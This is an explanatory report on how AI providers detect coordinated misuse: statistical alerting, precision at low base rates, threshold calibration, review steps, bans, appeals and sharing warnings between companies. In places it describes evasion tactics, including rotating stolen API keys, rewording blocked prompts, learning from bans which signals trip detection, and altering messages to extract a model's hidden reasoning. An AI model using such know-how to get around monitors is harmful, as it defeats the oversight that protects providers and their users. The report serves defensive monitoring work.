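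A provider can detect a small change much sooner by averaging over linked accounts than by checking each account separately. Random variation partly cancels out in the average, so averaging over independent accounts divides the standard deviation by the square root of their number. With 400 accounts, a standard deviation of 1 falls to 1/√400 = 0.05. If every account's use has risen by 0.2 standard deviations, the group's score is 0.2/0.05 = 4, although no single account looks unusual.

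Accounts are rarely independent, however. A holiday, an outage or a popular new feature can affect many customers at once, and averaging does not cancel variation that they share. If each pair of accounts has a correlation of ρ, the score for n accounts is

0.2 × √n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A correlation of only 0.01 between accounts, far too weak to notice in any one pair, lowers the score for 400 accounts from 4 to about 1.8.

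| Accounts in the group | Score if independent | Score with a correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 2.0 |

With this correlation, the score cannot rise above 2, however many accounts the provider adds. The provider can do more by removing the shared variation, for instance by subtracting the average change among similar accounts outside the group. If that reduced the correlation to 0.001, the score for 400 accounts would recover to about 3.4.

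The accounts also have to be linked correctly. If only 100 of the 400 accounts belong to the campaign and the rest are unchanged, the average increase is 0.05 standard deviations and the score is 1, even if the accounts are independent.

A provider must also choose the group by something other than the activity it will score. If it picked the 400 busiest of 10,000 ordinary accounts, their average score would be about 2.2 and the group would score 43, only because the accounts were selected for being busy. Grouping accounts by payment card or prompt template and then scoring their volume avoids this.

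Pilots are harder to detect this way because they use few accounts. A campaign with 400 accounts reaches a score of 4 if each account's use rises by 0.2 standard deviations, but a pilot with 25 accounts would need a rise of 0.8 in each. A pilot might still be detectable if its operator behaves more strangely, as the lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 different extraction attempts did. But a quiet pilot on a few accounts would probably not stand out in the volume of requests.

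### The cost of searching widely

If scores follow a normal distribution, a score above 4 occurs by chance about 32 times in a million. Such a score is strong evidence about a group the provider already had reason to suspect, but a provider that tests a million groups should expect about 32 of them even if there is no misuse. Testing each group every hour would produce about 760 a day.

The real number could be much higher. In the clumped distribution from the earlier example, a score above 4 occurs roughly once in 1,500 hours, about twenty times as often as the normal distribution predicts. A provider should therefore estimate these chances from its own past traffic.

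The strictest remedy is to make even one false alert unlikely. To keep the chance of any false alert in a million tests at 5%, the provider would need a threshold of about 5.3 instead of 4. The higher threshold would miss many real campaigns, and a provider with staff to review alerts can usually tolerate some false ones.

Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. The provider decides what share of its alerts may be chance results, say 10%. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the tests by p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing unusual is happening. Suppose 50 of a million tests have p-values of 5 in a million or less. Chance alone would produce about five, so roughly 10% of those 50 are probably flukes, and the provider can send all 50 for review. If only six tests had p-values that low, almost all of them could be flukes, and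 the procedure would require lower p-values.

At a false discovery rate of 10%, on average 90% of the alerts are real departures from the baseline, but not all of these are misuse. A customer who has just launched a successful app also departs from the baseline. The procedure filters out only chance fluctuations, so it can't distinguish that customer from a coordinated campaign.

Smaller companies get fewer chance alerts at the same threshold because they have fewer customers to test. A host that tests each of its 1,000 customers once can set its threshold at 3 and expect about one chance alert, while a provider with a million customers would get about 1,350. The larger provider would have more precise baselines, but a pilot might stand out more at the small host, though the host may not be looking for one.

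A warning from another company helps for the same reason. If it describes a prompt template that only 100 of the provider's groups use, the provider can test only those groups with a threshold of 2.3 and expect about one alert by chance. Signs that would be too weak to act on in a general search can then be worth reviewing.

### From error rates to precision

Precision, the share of alerts that point to harmful accounts, depends on the base rate, the recall and the false positive rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the formula, which in words is

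precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate).

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 500 of them harmful, and a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The monitor flags 400 harmful accounts and 9,995 innocent ones, so its precision is under 4%. For half of the alerts to be correct, it could flag only 400 innocent accounts, a false positive rate of about 0.04%.

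That is a demanding standard, far below the 1.47% to 4.30% that Brown and colleagues measured for conversations in their larger test.

Raising recall would barely improve precision. A monitor that caught all 500 harmful accounts with the same 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 4.8%. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as checkers of academic citations, reports a similar pattern. If 2% of citations are invented, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer invented citations, but 9.3% of its flags are correct because it raises far fewer false alarms.

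The base rate of 1 in 2,000 is made up, and providers do not publish a real one for coordinated misuse. For a different problem, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which means about 1 in 2,100 would not. This estimate covers a model's outputs before other safeguards act on them, not harmful accounts, so it shows only that base rates this low occur in practice.

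Test results can hide the problem. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision is misleading when test data contain too many attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) mentions a data set in which 40% of the cases were attacks. On data like that, the monitor in the example would have a precision of 98%.

### Adding a second check

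A second check can remove most of the false alerts if it uses different evidence. For example, the second check might flag 90% of harmful accounts and 5% of innocent ones, and the provider would review only the accounts that both checks flag.

| | Harmful accounts | Innocent accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 400 | 9,995 | 3.8% |
| With an independent second check | 360 | 500 | 42% |
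| With a second check that uses the same evidence | 360 | 4,998 | 6.7% |

The last row assumes that the second check also flags half of the innocent accounts that the first one flagged. This is likely if both checks use the same text. If a small classifier flags a security tester's prompts as an attack, a larger model may well flag them too. A payment card shared with a banned account would be more independent evidence, since innocent people whose prompts look suspicious have no particular reason to share one.

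In practice, the second check often reads the same text. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which fast, cheap models screen everything and a language model judges the unclear cases. According to Alfano and colleagues, companies often pair classifiers that read a model's activations with a language model in the same way. This saves money, and the second model may correct the first one's obvious mistakes. But a provider can't multiply the two error rates to get the combined rate.

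*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that monitors caught a larger share of the harmful requests a model refused than of those it answered, so the monitors added less protection than their overall recall suggested.

Combining checks can reduce precision. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, an ensemble of image detectors had a false positive rate 9.4 times that of one detector used alone. If 1% of images were AI-generated, the single detector's precision would be 57% and the ensemble's 13%.

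A second check also loses some real cases, 40 harmful accounts in the example, and can't recover the 100 that the first check missed.

### What network security learned

Computer security researchers faced the base-rate problem long before AI providers did. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day. If there are two attempted intrusions a day and each affects ten records, the base rate is 20 affected records in a million.

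Even a detector that flagged every record of an intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be right. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be right. Axelsson thought that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a system, even with enough time to investigate every alert.

Axelsson (2000), in *Base-Rate Fallacy*, compared this requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour, had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to meeting the requirement, but it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests. Axelsson left open whether anomaly detection could meet the requirement, and wrote that proving it could not would take just as much work.

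Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised a broader objection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, but an anomaly detector has to find things that do not. Ordinary network traffic is so varied that new, harmless behaviour appears all the time, and an analyst cannot tell whether something is an attack just from an alert that it is unusual. The paper won an award for its lasting impact, according to Corelight (2020), a security company that both researchers helped to found.

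Erbacher found that by 2022, false alarm rates had fallen at most tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data had grown by more than that. In Erbacher's example, a large network has about 120 million incoming packets an hour, and a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, or about 443,000 an hour. If an analyst can check 12 alerts an hour, checking them all would take nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

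In this example, the review workload depends on the unit being checked as well as the error rate. A sensible team wouldn't review every packet separately, and grouping packets into connections would greatly reduce the work. Similarly, an AI provider can review one alert about a campaign instead of hundreds about the accounts in it. Erbacher also recommends studying false alarms as carefully as real attacks, to learn which kinds a system could remove automatically.

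Other researchers changed the response to an alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes calculating how long to wait before acting, rather than acting on every signal or ignoring them all. More recent systems use language models to reason about the evidence, and *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) presents this as an answer to the doubts of Axelsson and of Sommer and Paxson. As its title suggests, attackers can try to manipulate these systems by poisoning their knowledge sources or injecting prompts.

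AI providers have a clear advantage over network defenders because, when a group of accounts looks unusual, an investigator can often read the conversations to find out what the accounts were doing. But for customers with zero data retention, the provider may have little more than the kind of unexplained anomaly that Sommer and Paxson warned about.

### When real traffic differs from the test

To set a threshold, a provider usually runs its monitor on traffic it believes is benign and picks the score that only a chosen share of that traffic exceeds. Confirming a very low false positive rate takes a lot of data. A monitor that raises no false alerts in 192 benign cases could still have a false positive rate of about 1.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.04%, the provider would need about 7,500 benign cases with no false alerts.

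Small errors in the false positive rate create a lot of extra work at scale. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day. At a false positive rate of 1%, analysts have to review about 500 legitimate emails, and at 1.5% about 750. The paper tests conformal calibration, a way of choosing thresholds that allows for the limited size of the sample used to set them. The method's guarantee holds only if later traffic resembles that sample.

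A threshold chosen to flag a given share of test prompts often flags a different share in real use. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors with thresholds set to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the model it was protecting.

Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5% but lowered recall. For the Llama-2 model, the average share of attacks caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that recall against one family of jailbreaks rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A provider should therefore check recall separately for each kind of misuse, because a good average can hide one that the monitor almost never catches.

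The same threshold can flag different shares of two collections of conversations, even when both are real. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another.

A change in legitimate work can have a much larger effect. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a threshold that produced no alerts in 192 harmless test cases for either of two models. When the researchers changed the request templates and document formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. A provider may see a similar jump when customers start using its model for something new, so it should regularly check its false positive rate for each type of customer.

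### Choosing the threshold

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious computer commands, accepts the base-rate argument but, unlike Axelsson, argues that extra false alarms, with analysts to sort through them, are better than missed attacks. Which view is right depends on how serious each kind of error is.

If reviewing an account costs c and catching a harmful one prevents damage worth B, a review is worthwhile when the chance that the account is harmful exceeds c/B. The table uses made-up figures to compare two kinds of misuse.

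| | Spam | Dangerous biology |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Cost of a review | $50 | $50 |
| Damage prevented | $200 | $1 million |
| Review if the chance of harm is above | 1 in 4 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Evidence must multiply the odds by | 33 | 50 |

The provider should accept far more false alerts about dangerous biology than about spam. A borderline spam alert is wrong three times in four, while a borderline biology alert is wrong 19,999 times in 20,000 and still worth reviewing. Even so, the biology monitor should require slightly stronger evidence than the spam monitor before raising an alert, because biological misuse is so much rarer. A severe risk justifies a more sensitive alarm only if its severity outweighs its rarity.

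If B is large enough, the formula implies reviewing everybody. If the damage were $1 billion, the cut-off would be 1 in 20 million, well below the base rate. No provider has the staff for this, and reading every customer's conversations would reduce their privacy, a harm the $50 doesn't include. It may then be better to restrict the dangerous capability to approved users than to make the alarm more sensitive. OpenAI significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

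The harm a false alert does also depends on the response to it. A short review may never affect the customer, but an automatic block can interrupt work at a hospital or bank. Alfano and colleagues also warn that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable. The same monitor can therefore have a low threshold for review and a much higher one for blocking.

Reviewers' time also limits how many alerts a provider can check. At Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour, the 10,395 alerts in the earlier example would take about 866 hours. A provider with less time than that can rank its alerts by the chance of harm multiplied by the damage a review might prevent, and review the highest-ranked first.

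The damage counted for a pilot should include the damage from the campaign it may lead to. The pilot itself may hurt nobody, so a provider that counted only the harm already done would rank it last. If a pilot has a 10% chance of leading to a campaign that costs $1 million, catching it is worth up to $100,000, provided that catching it would stop the campaign.

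## Reviewing an alert and deciding what to do

Suppose a monitor flags 180 new accounts that together sent 9,000 requests in a week. Every request follows the same template, giving a programming exercise and asking for the full reasoning behind the solution. The accounts could belong to a distillation campaign or to students on a university course, and a reviewer has to find out which before deciding what to do.

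### The order of a review

The reviewer can start with account records and open private conversations only if the records don't settle the question.

1. What was unusual? The reviewer writes down what set off the alert. Here it was a template that nobody had used a month earlier. The volume, 50 requests per account, is ordinary. A written reason makes it harder to hunt for some other oddity if the first one turns out to be innocent.
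2. Are the accounts really linked? Of the 180 accounts, 150 use one university's network, but each has its own phone number. The network and the template should not count as two separate pieces of evidence, because a class would share both.
3. Which innocent explanations fit? The reviewer works out what each explanation predicts. Students would all ask about the same exercises. A distillation operator would mostly want different ones, since hundreds of answers to one exercise add little to a training set. The 9,000 requests cover only 40 exercises, which points to a course.
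4. What does the content show? The reviewer reads a random sample of accounts and also the most suspicious ones. A random sample of 20 is enough to judge what the group is mostly doing. But if nine of the 180 accounts were up to something else, the sample would miss all nine about one time in three.
5. Who is likely to be responsible? The account holder, the person typing and the organisation behind them can all be different, as they were in the Moonshot and DeepSeek relays.
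6. How sure is the reviewer? Whether misuse took place and who was behind it need separate answers, because the evidence for one can be much stronger than for the other.

In this case, the follow-up questions vary in style and contain different beginners' mistakes, so the reviewer closes the alert and records the template as known to be harmless.

Careful wording helps with the last two questions. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a banned cluster of ChatGPT accounts used to produce comments and cartoons criticising American technology policy. OpenAI says the accounts "likely originated in China", which is a more limited claim than naming an agency. The users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, but so do many innocent people. Their requests for help with work reports and with systems for monitoring social media are better evidence that they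 were doing this as a job.

A reviewer's confidence should also depend on how often similar alerts have been right. If one in 15 has been right, the odds of misuse start at 1 to 14. Suppose the reviewer then finds that the accounts share a proxy with a banned account farm, a link that is 20 times as common in real campaigns as in false alerts. The odds rise to 20 to 14, or a 59% chance of misuse. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise the chance to 97%.

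### Innocent look-alikes

| Innocent case | Why it looks like a campaign | What separates it from one |
|---|---|---|
| A class using one template | Many new accounts send almost the same prompt | The accounts repeat a few exercises, and use drops after the deadline |
| A company with many staff accounts | Shared card, network and type of laptop | Staff do different kinds of work, and the company confirms the accounts through a contact the provider finds independently |
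| Safety researchers | Many variations on a forbidden request | A project agreed with the provider, or a written plan that predates the alert |
| A benchmark run | Thousands of prompts in a fixed format within hours | The questions match a known test, and the run stops when the test is complete |
| A popular app | One template and heavy traffic from unknown people | The reviewer can download the app and see the template at work |
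| Users behind one network | Strangers share an address | The group falls apart when the reviewer ignores the address |

Some of these tests are easy to get around. Zhipu built its hacking exercises from public data, so a match with public material does not prove that a customer is only running a benchmark. The reviewer can learn more from what the customer collects, because someone measuring a model's accuracy needs its answers and has little use for its hidden reasoning. Downloading an app also proves little on its own, because the fake dating apps were public and their instructions to Claude looked ordinary. The reviewer would have had to notice that the apps advertised their AI personas as human.

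Security testers are harder to judge because their work resembles an attack and some attackers also do legitimate testing. According to Anthropic, one hacker linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group claimed to have earned bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) from two companies the same hacker had broken into and extorted. A record of genuine bounties therefore doesn't show that a tester has permission to test the current target, so the reviewer needs confirmation from the company that owns the systems.

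People can also join a suspicious network without knowing it. In *Appeal for Antigravity account ban*, a post on Google's developer forum, a university teacher says that an AI model recommended a tool for connecting Claude Code to Antigravity, Google's programming service. The tool passed the teacher's login through a proxy, which broke Google's terms, and Google banned the account. The post gives only the teacher's version of events, but the mistake is plausible. A reviewer could check whether the account served one person's hobby projects or many people's requests.

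### When the account holder is a victim

The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys from the companies they broke into. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity service and continue an attack on a non-profit organisation. One affiliate also used the key to work on a shop for stolen payment cards whose web address imitated that of the French police.

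Anthropic says criminals can sell a stolen key, use it to run computing at someone else's expense, or hide their activity among the owner's. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

A reviewer can check whether a key was stolen by looking for two kinds of use on it. If a shop's customer-service traffic continues as before while someone uses the same key from new addresses, in another language, to scan for vulnerable servers, theft is a more likely explanation than misuse by the shop. A reseller might falsely claim that its key was stolen, but the claim is more believable from a customer with two years of ordinary use than from one who joined last week.

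The provider should cancel the stolen key at once but keep the customer's account open, and contact the customer using details it held before the theft. It should also keep the records, which the customer may need to find out how the thieves got in. Anthropic describes malware that stays on the customer's computer and sends each new login to the thieves, so a new key may not be enough unless the customer cleans the computer first.

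### Choosing a response

| Response | Harm if the customer is innocent | What it reveals to an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Staff read private conversations | Nothing, if the service behaves as usual |
| Slow down | Work takes longer, and the customer may not know why | Little at first, since services also slow down for ordinary reasons |
| Require an identity check | Loss of privacy, and loss of access for people without suitable documents | Which accounts are under suspicion |
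| Block requests | Interrupted work | Which prompts to reword |
| Ban one account | Loss of work, money and access | That the provider has found this account but perhaps not the others |
| Ban the cluster | A whole company or class loses access at once | Which accounts the provider connected, and which it missed |
| Tell the police | An investigation that may be hard to undo | Usually nothing until the police act |

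Watching the accounts without intervening lets the provider map a campaign before the operator reacts, but the misuse continues in the meantime. This approach suits a slow distillation campaign better than an attack on a hospital, which the provider should interrupt at once.

Operators can also use visible responses to test ways of avoiding detection. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. An operator could use blocked prompts and banned accounts in the same way. This is a reason to act against a whole cluster at once, because removing one account a day would let the operator work out how each was detected.

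Identity checks are a useful middle option, but passing one is weak evidence of innocence. GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies, had software that automatically completed identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces. The criminal also sent victims to fake verification pages that relayed a genuine check, then took over the verified session.

How certain a provider needs to be before acting depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose banning a harmful account prevents $1,000 of damage, but banning an innocent business costs it $9,000. An identity check prevents only $500 of damage on average, because some operators pass it, and causes an innocent customer $20 of inconvenience. If the chance of misuse is 59%, the check is worth about $290 on average, while a ban loses about $3,100. At 97%, the ban is worth about $700 and the check about $480. With these invented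 figures, a ban becomes the better choice at about 95%.

A cluster ban needs more care than this calculation suggests, because a mistake is likely to affect every account at once. If the reviewer is 97% sure that 60 accounts form a campaign, the remaining 3% is mostly the chance that all 60 are innocent, perhaps because they belong to the entire staff of one company.

### What the companies do

Anthropic traces proxy accounts to an organisation before acting, which helps it remove more of a campaign at once. A determined operator can still get back in, as Alibaba did by moving to a second pool of accounts. When Anthropic is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. When it sees signs such as resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require an identity check, and it bans accounts that fail.

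A provider can also act on the violation that is easiest to prove. In two of Anthropic's biology cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from places where Claude is not offered, so the company did not have to establish what the researchers intended.

OpenAI also bans whole networks. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of an OpenAI post from November, reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week. OpenAI says it aims to make distillation slower and more expensive and to leave the operators with less data.

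A provider can take some measures without finding anyone guilty of misuse. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that since about 2 November OpenAI has limited how many paid accounts can share one device or payment card. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning, a common trick for extracting that reasoning. Such limits inconvenience some honest customers, including families who share a card.

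Google banned several hundred paying subscribers for using its models through OpenClaw, an outside program for running AI agents, according to 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026). Google said this "malicious use" had made the service worse for others. In *Unresolved outlier after early-March appeals*, a thread on Google's forum, one customer reports losing access a day after connecting another outside tool to Antigravity. The customer appealed and promised not to do it again, but was still banned more than 17 days later. A warning or a block on the tool would probably have been enough for someone who made this mistake once.

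### How many bans providers reverse

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the company's latest counts, which cover bans for every reason and not only coordinated misuse.

| | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) counts only 690,000 bans in the first half of 2025. The trade in fraudulent accounts probably explains much of the recent jump, since one reseller can open thousands. The higher share of successful appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became better at correcting them.

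The 42,000 reversals equal about 0.4% of the bans in the same six months, but this is not the rate of wrongful bans, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Account farms have little reason to appeal, since a new account is cheaper. Innocent people may also give up, open another account or switch to a competitor. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That estimate is almost certainly far too high, given how many of the banned accounts belong to account farms, but the published figures don't show by how much.

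Counts of reversals also leave out innocent people whose appeals failed, and they may include guilty customers whom a provider restored as a second chance.

A provider could measure the rate of mistaken bans directly by having experienced staff re-examine a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone appealed. If they found 20 mistakes among 1,000 bans, the true rate would probably be between 1.3% and 3.1%, or roughly 150,000 to 350,000 of the 11.4 million bans. The staff would still miss mistakes that the records do not reveal.

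### Wrongful bans and what an appeal needs

OpenAI has admitted that it suspended a number of accounts by mistake on 5 June 2026, and it restored them the same day. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status log, attributes the suspensions to an unspecified "issue".

In another case, OpenAI banned a security researcher known as @log4j on 23 October for "Cyber Abuse". According to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), he had been using OpenAI's tools to study the software in his own Samsung television. He lost access to about $500 of credit. Eleven days later OpenAI apologised and restored the account. An OpenAI researcher said that the line between acceptable and forbidden work is hard to draw. *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (Puri, 2026) also reports that OpenAI called such blocks accidental.

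In April 2026 Anthropic cut off all 60-plus accounts at Belo, a legitimate company, without explaining why. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that the only way to appeal was an online form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and the ban was apparently a false positive, probably from an automated system. Belo's complaint drew public attention, but a less visible customer's might not.

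Other complaints remain unresolved. 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026) describes a paying ChatGPT customer whom OpenAI banned in November over a supposed link to a closed account. The customer appealed, denying ever having another account, and OpenAI upheld the ban about an hour later. A guilty reseller would say the same thing, so the denial proves little. But an innocent person can't explain the link without knowing what it is or which account it involves.

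For an appeal to be adequate, the provider has to give the customer a reason they can answer. A customer told "Your payment card also appears on a closed account" could explain that a former employer had supplied the card. The same message would also show someone running coordinated accounts that they need to change cards, so the provider should name the kind of evidence without disclosing every match or the threshold. When naming even the kind of evidence would endanger an investigation, a second reviewer who took no part in the ban should see the full evidence.

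Customers also need to be able to reach the appeal form. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* requires a banned user to log in to open it, which is a problem for anyone who has also lost their login. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an agricultural technology company says Anthropic banned its whole organisation but left its separate API account running and sent a renewal bill for it. The managers could not see the bill because Anthropic had blocked their email addresses. The company did not know whether its conversations about fertiliser had caused the ban, and had no reply to its appeal after a day and a half.

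A day and a half is a long time for a business that depends on the service. The provider could answer such appeals first and, if the suspected misuse isn't urgent, ask the company's named contact for an explanation before banning everyone. It should also let customers retrieve their work. Anthropic lets banned subscribers export their data, but some banned ChatGPT users say they can no longer open their notes and diaries.

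When a provider discovers a faulty rule, it should re-examine everyone the rule affected, including people who lost an appeal or never made one. A reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, acknowledges that one user's appeal may have been processed before the company rolled out its fix for the mass suspension. It adds that users who are still suspended probably need an individual review.

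## Sharing warnings between companies

A company that notices a pilot can warn others only by passing on something they can recognise. A warning that "someone is testing a fraud scheme" gives them nothing to search for. A useful warning contains an identifier, a description of behaviour or a question, and some of these stay useful much longer than others.

| What a company shares | Example | What the recipient can do | When it goes stale |
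|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | An email address, payment card or network address | Look for an exact match | Hours or days for network addresses, perhaps weeks for cards and phone numbers |
| Description of behaviour | A fixed prompt or an unusual sequence of tasks | Recognise an operator who has opened new accounts | When the operator changes method, perhaps after weeks or months |
| Question | "Do you see this too?" | Check a suspicion that is too weak to act on | When the recipient deletes the relevant records, often after 30 days |

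These times are rough estimates. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that relay operators replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update a blacklist. A prompt can stay in use longer. Alibaba, for example, had reason to keep its fixed prompt when it changed accounts.

A company can seek help without accusing anyone by asking other companies to check their own records, as IBIA does with its member bookmakers. A company that finds nothing should repeat the search later, because the operator may start using its service a week after the first check.

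### An exchange between two companies

Suppose a small host that rents out open-weight models notices 25 accounts giving a model business emails, apparently stolen, and asking which customers might accept a change of bank details. Every answer has seven labelled fields, and the last is a "patience score" from 1 to 9. The accounts have sent only 4,000 requests in two weeks, so the host suspects a trial run and contacts a frontier provider.

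| What the host sends | What the provider finds |
|---|---|
| 25 email addresses and six payment cards | No matches |
| 40 network addresses | One match, a VPN address that 3,000 of its customers use |
| A description of the seven fields and the task | Three groups of accounts |
| "Do you see this too, and since when?" | An answer, once reviewers have looked at the three groups |

Two of the groups belong to makers of invoicing software and use every field except the patience score. The third group has 14 accounts, opened the previous Friday, that use all seven fields on emails from several unrelated companies. The provider's reviewers read a sample and conclude that these accounts are part of the same fraud, at an early stage.

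The provider tells the host when the accounts appeared and that they also ask for replies in Portuguese. The host searches for that combination and finds four accounts it had missed. Neither company has sent the other any of the stolen emails, and each decides for itself whether to ban its accounts.

The provider found nothing useful by searching for the identifiers, and the shared VPN address could have led a careless reviewer to 3,000 innocent people. The description worked because it was specific. If the host had mentioned only "invoice fraud", the provider's search might have matched thousands of accountants.

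### Matching lists without revealing them

Companies often hash identifiers before sharing them. A hash function turns an email address or phone number into a fixed-length string that nobody can directly reverse. But anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and one graphics card can compute billions of common hashes a second, so it could try them all within seconds. Email addresses are more varied, but an attacker can work through lists of addresses from old data breaches. Adding a secret key to the hash keeps outsiders from doing this, but the companies that hold the key still can.

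Private set intersection solves more of the problem by letting two companies find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. In one common version, both companies use the same public method to turn each entry into a number, and each chooses a secret exponent.

In this toy example, the companies keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Company A's secret is 5, company B's is 7, and both have a card whose number is 3.

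1. A calculates 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 13, and sends 13 to B.
2. B raises 13 to the power of 7, gets a remainder of 9, and returns it.
3. B also sends its own version of the card, 3⁷, which leaves a remainder of 2.
4. A raises 2 to the power of 5 and gets 9 as well.

The results agree because the order of the exponents doesn't matter, so A learns that the card is on both lists. If B also has a card whose number is 4, A gets 16 for it, which matches nothing on A's list and doesn't reveal the card. Real systems use far larger numbers so that nobody can work out the secrets.

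A dishonest company could still put every possible phone number on its own list and learn every number on its partner's list. The companies therefore need to limit the size of their lists and check where the entries came from. The method also can't show that an account on either list did anything wrong.

Neither hashing nor private set intersection can find an operator who uses different cards, phones and addresses at each company. Finding no matches is therefore weak evidence that the two companies have no operator in common.

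CNAS suggests that companies also share hashes of suspicious prompts, as members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism do with terrorist images and videos. Changing one word of a prompt completely changes an ordinary hash. A hash designed to give similar results for similar texts would still match after some rewording, but it would reveal more about the text and produce more false matches.

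### The Frontier Model Forum

The main formal channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards.
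- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them. Members can share likely culprits and technical indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The agreement covers serious risks to national security and public safety. Distillation falls under the category of threats, but the invoice fraud in the example might not fit any category.

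The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It does not give the number of warnings or describe any campaign that a warning helped to stop. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* had described the details of how the agreement was used as unclear, and the update does little to clarify them.

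The Frontier Model Forum's rules do suit early warnings in one respect. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that near misses and other early signs belong in voluntary channels, because companies would share less if sharing a suspicion could trigger a legal duty to report it. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to detect threats or improve safeguards.

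Only members can take part so far. The February update described a planned trial with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers, and in May the Frontier Model Forum still called this future work. Its *Publications* page, with entries up to the end of July 2026, lists no announcement that an outside company has joined.

In April 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the three companies were using the forum to share information about distillation, but were unsure how much competition law allowed them to share. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that the forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress two months later that competition law had made members cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and that they had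 not yet talked about countering it. Both accounts can be true if the companies exchange signs of distillation but do not plan a joint response.

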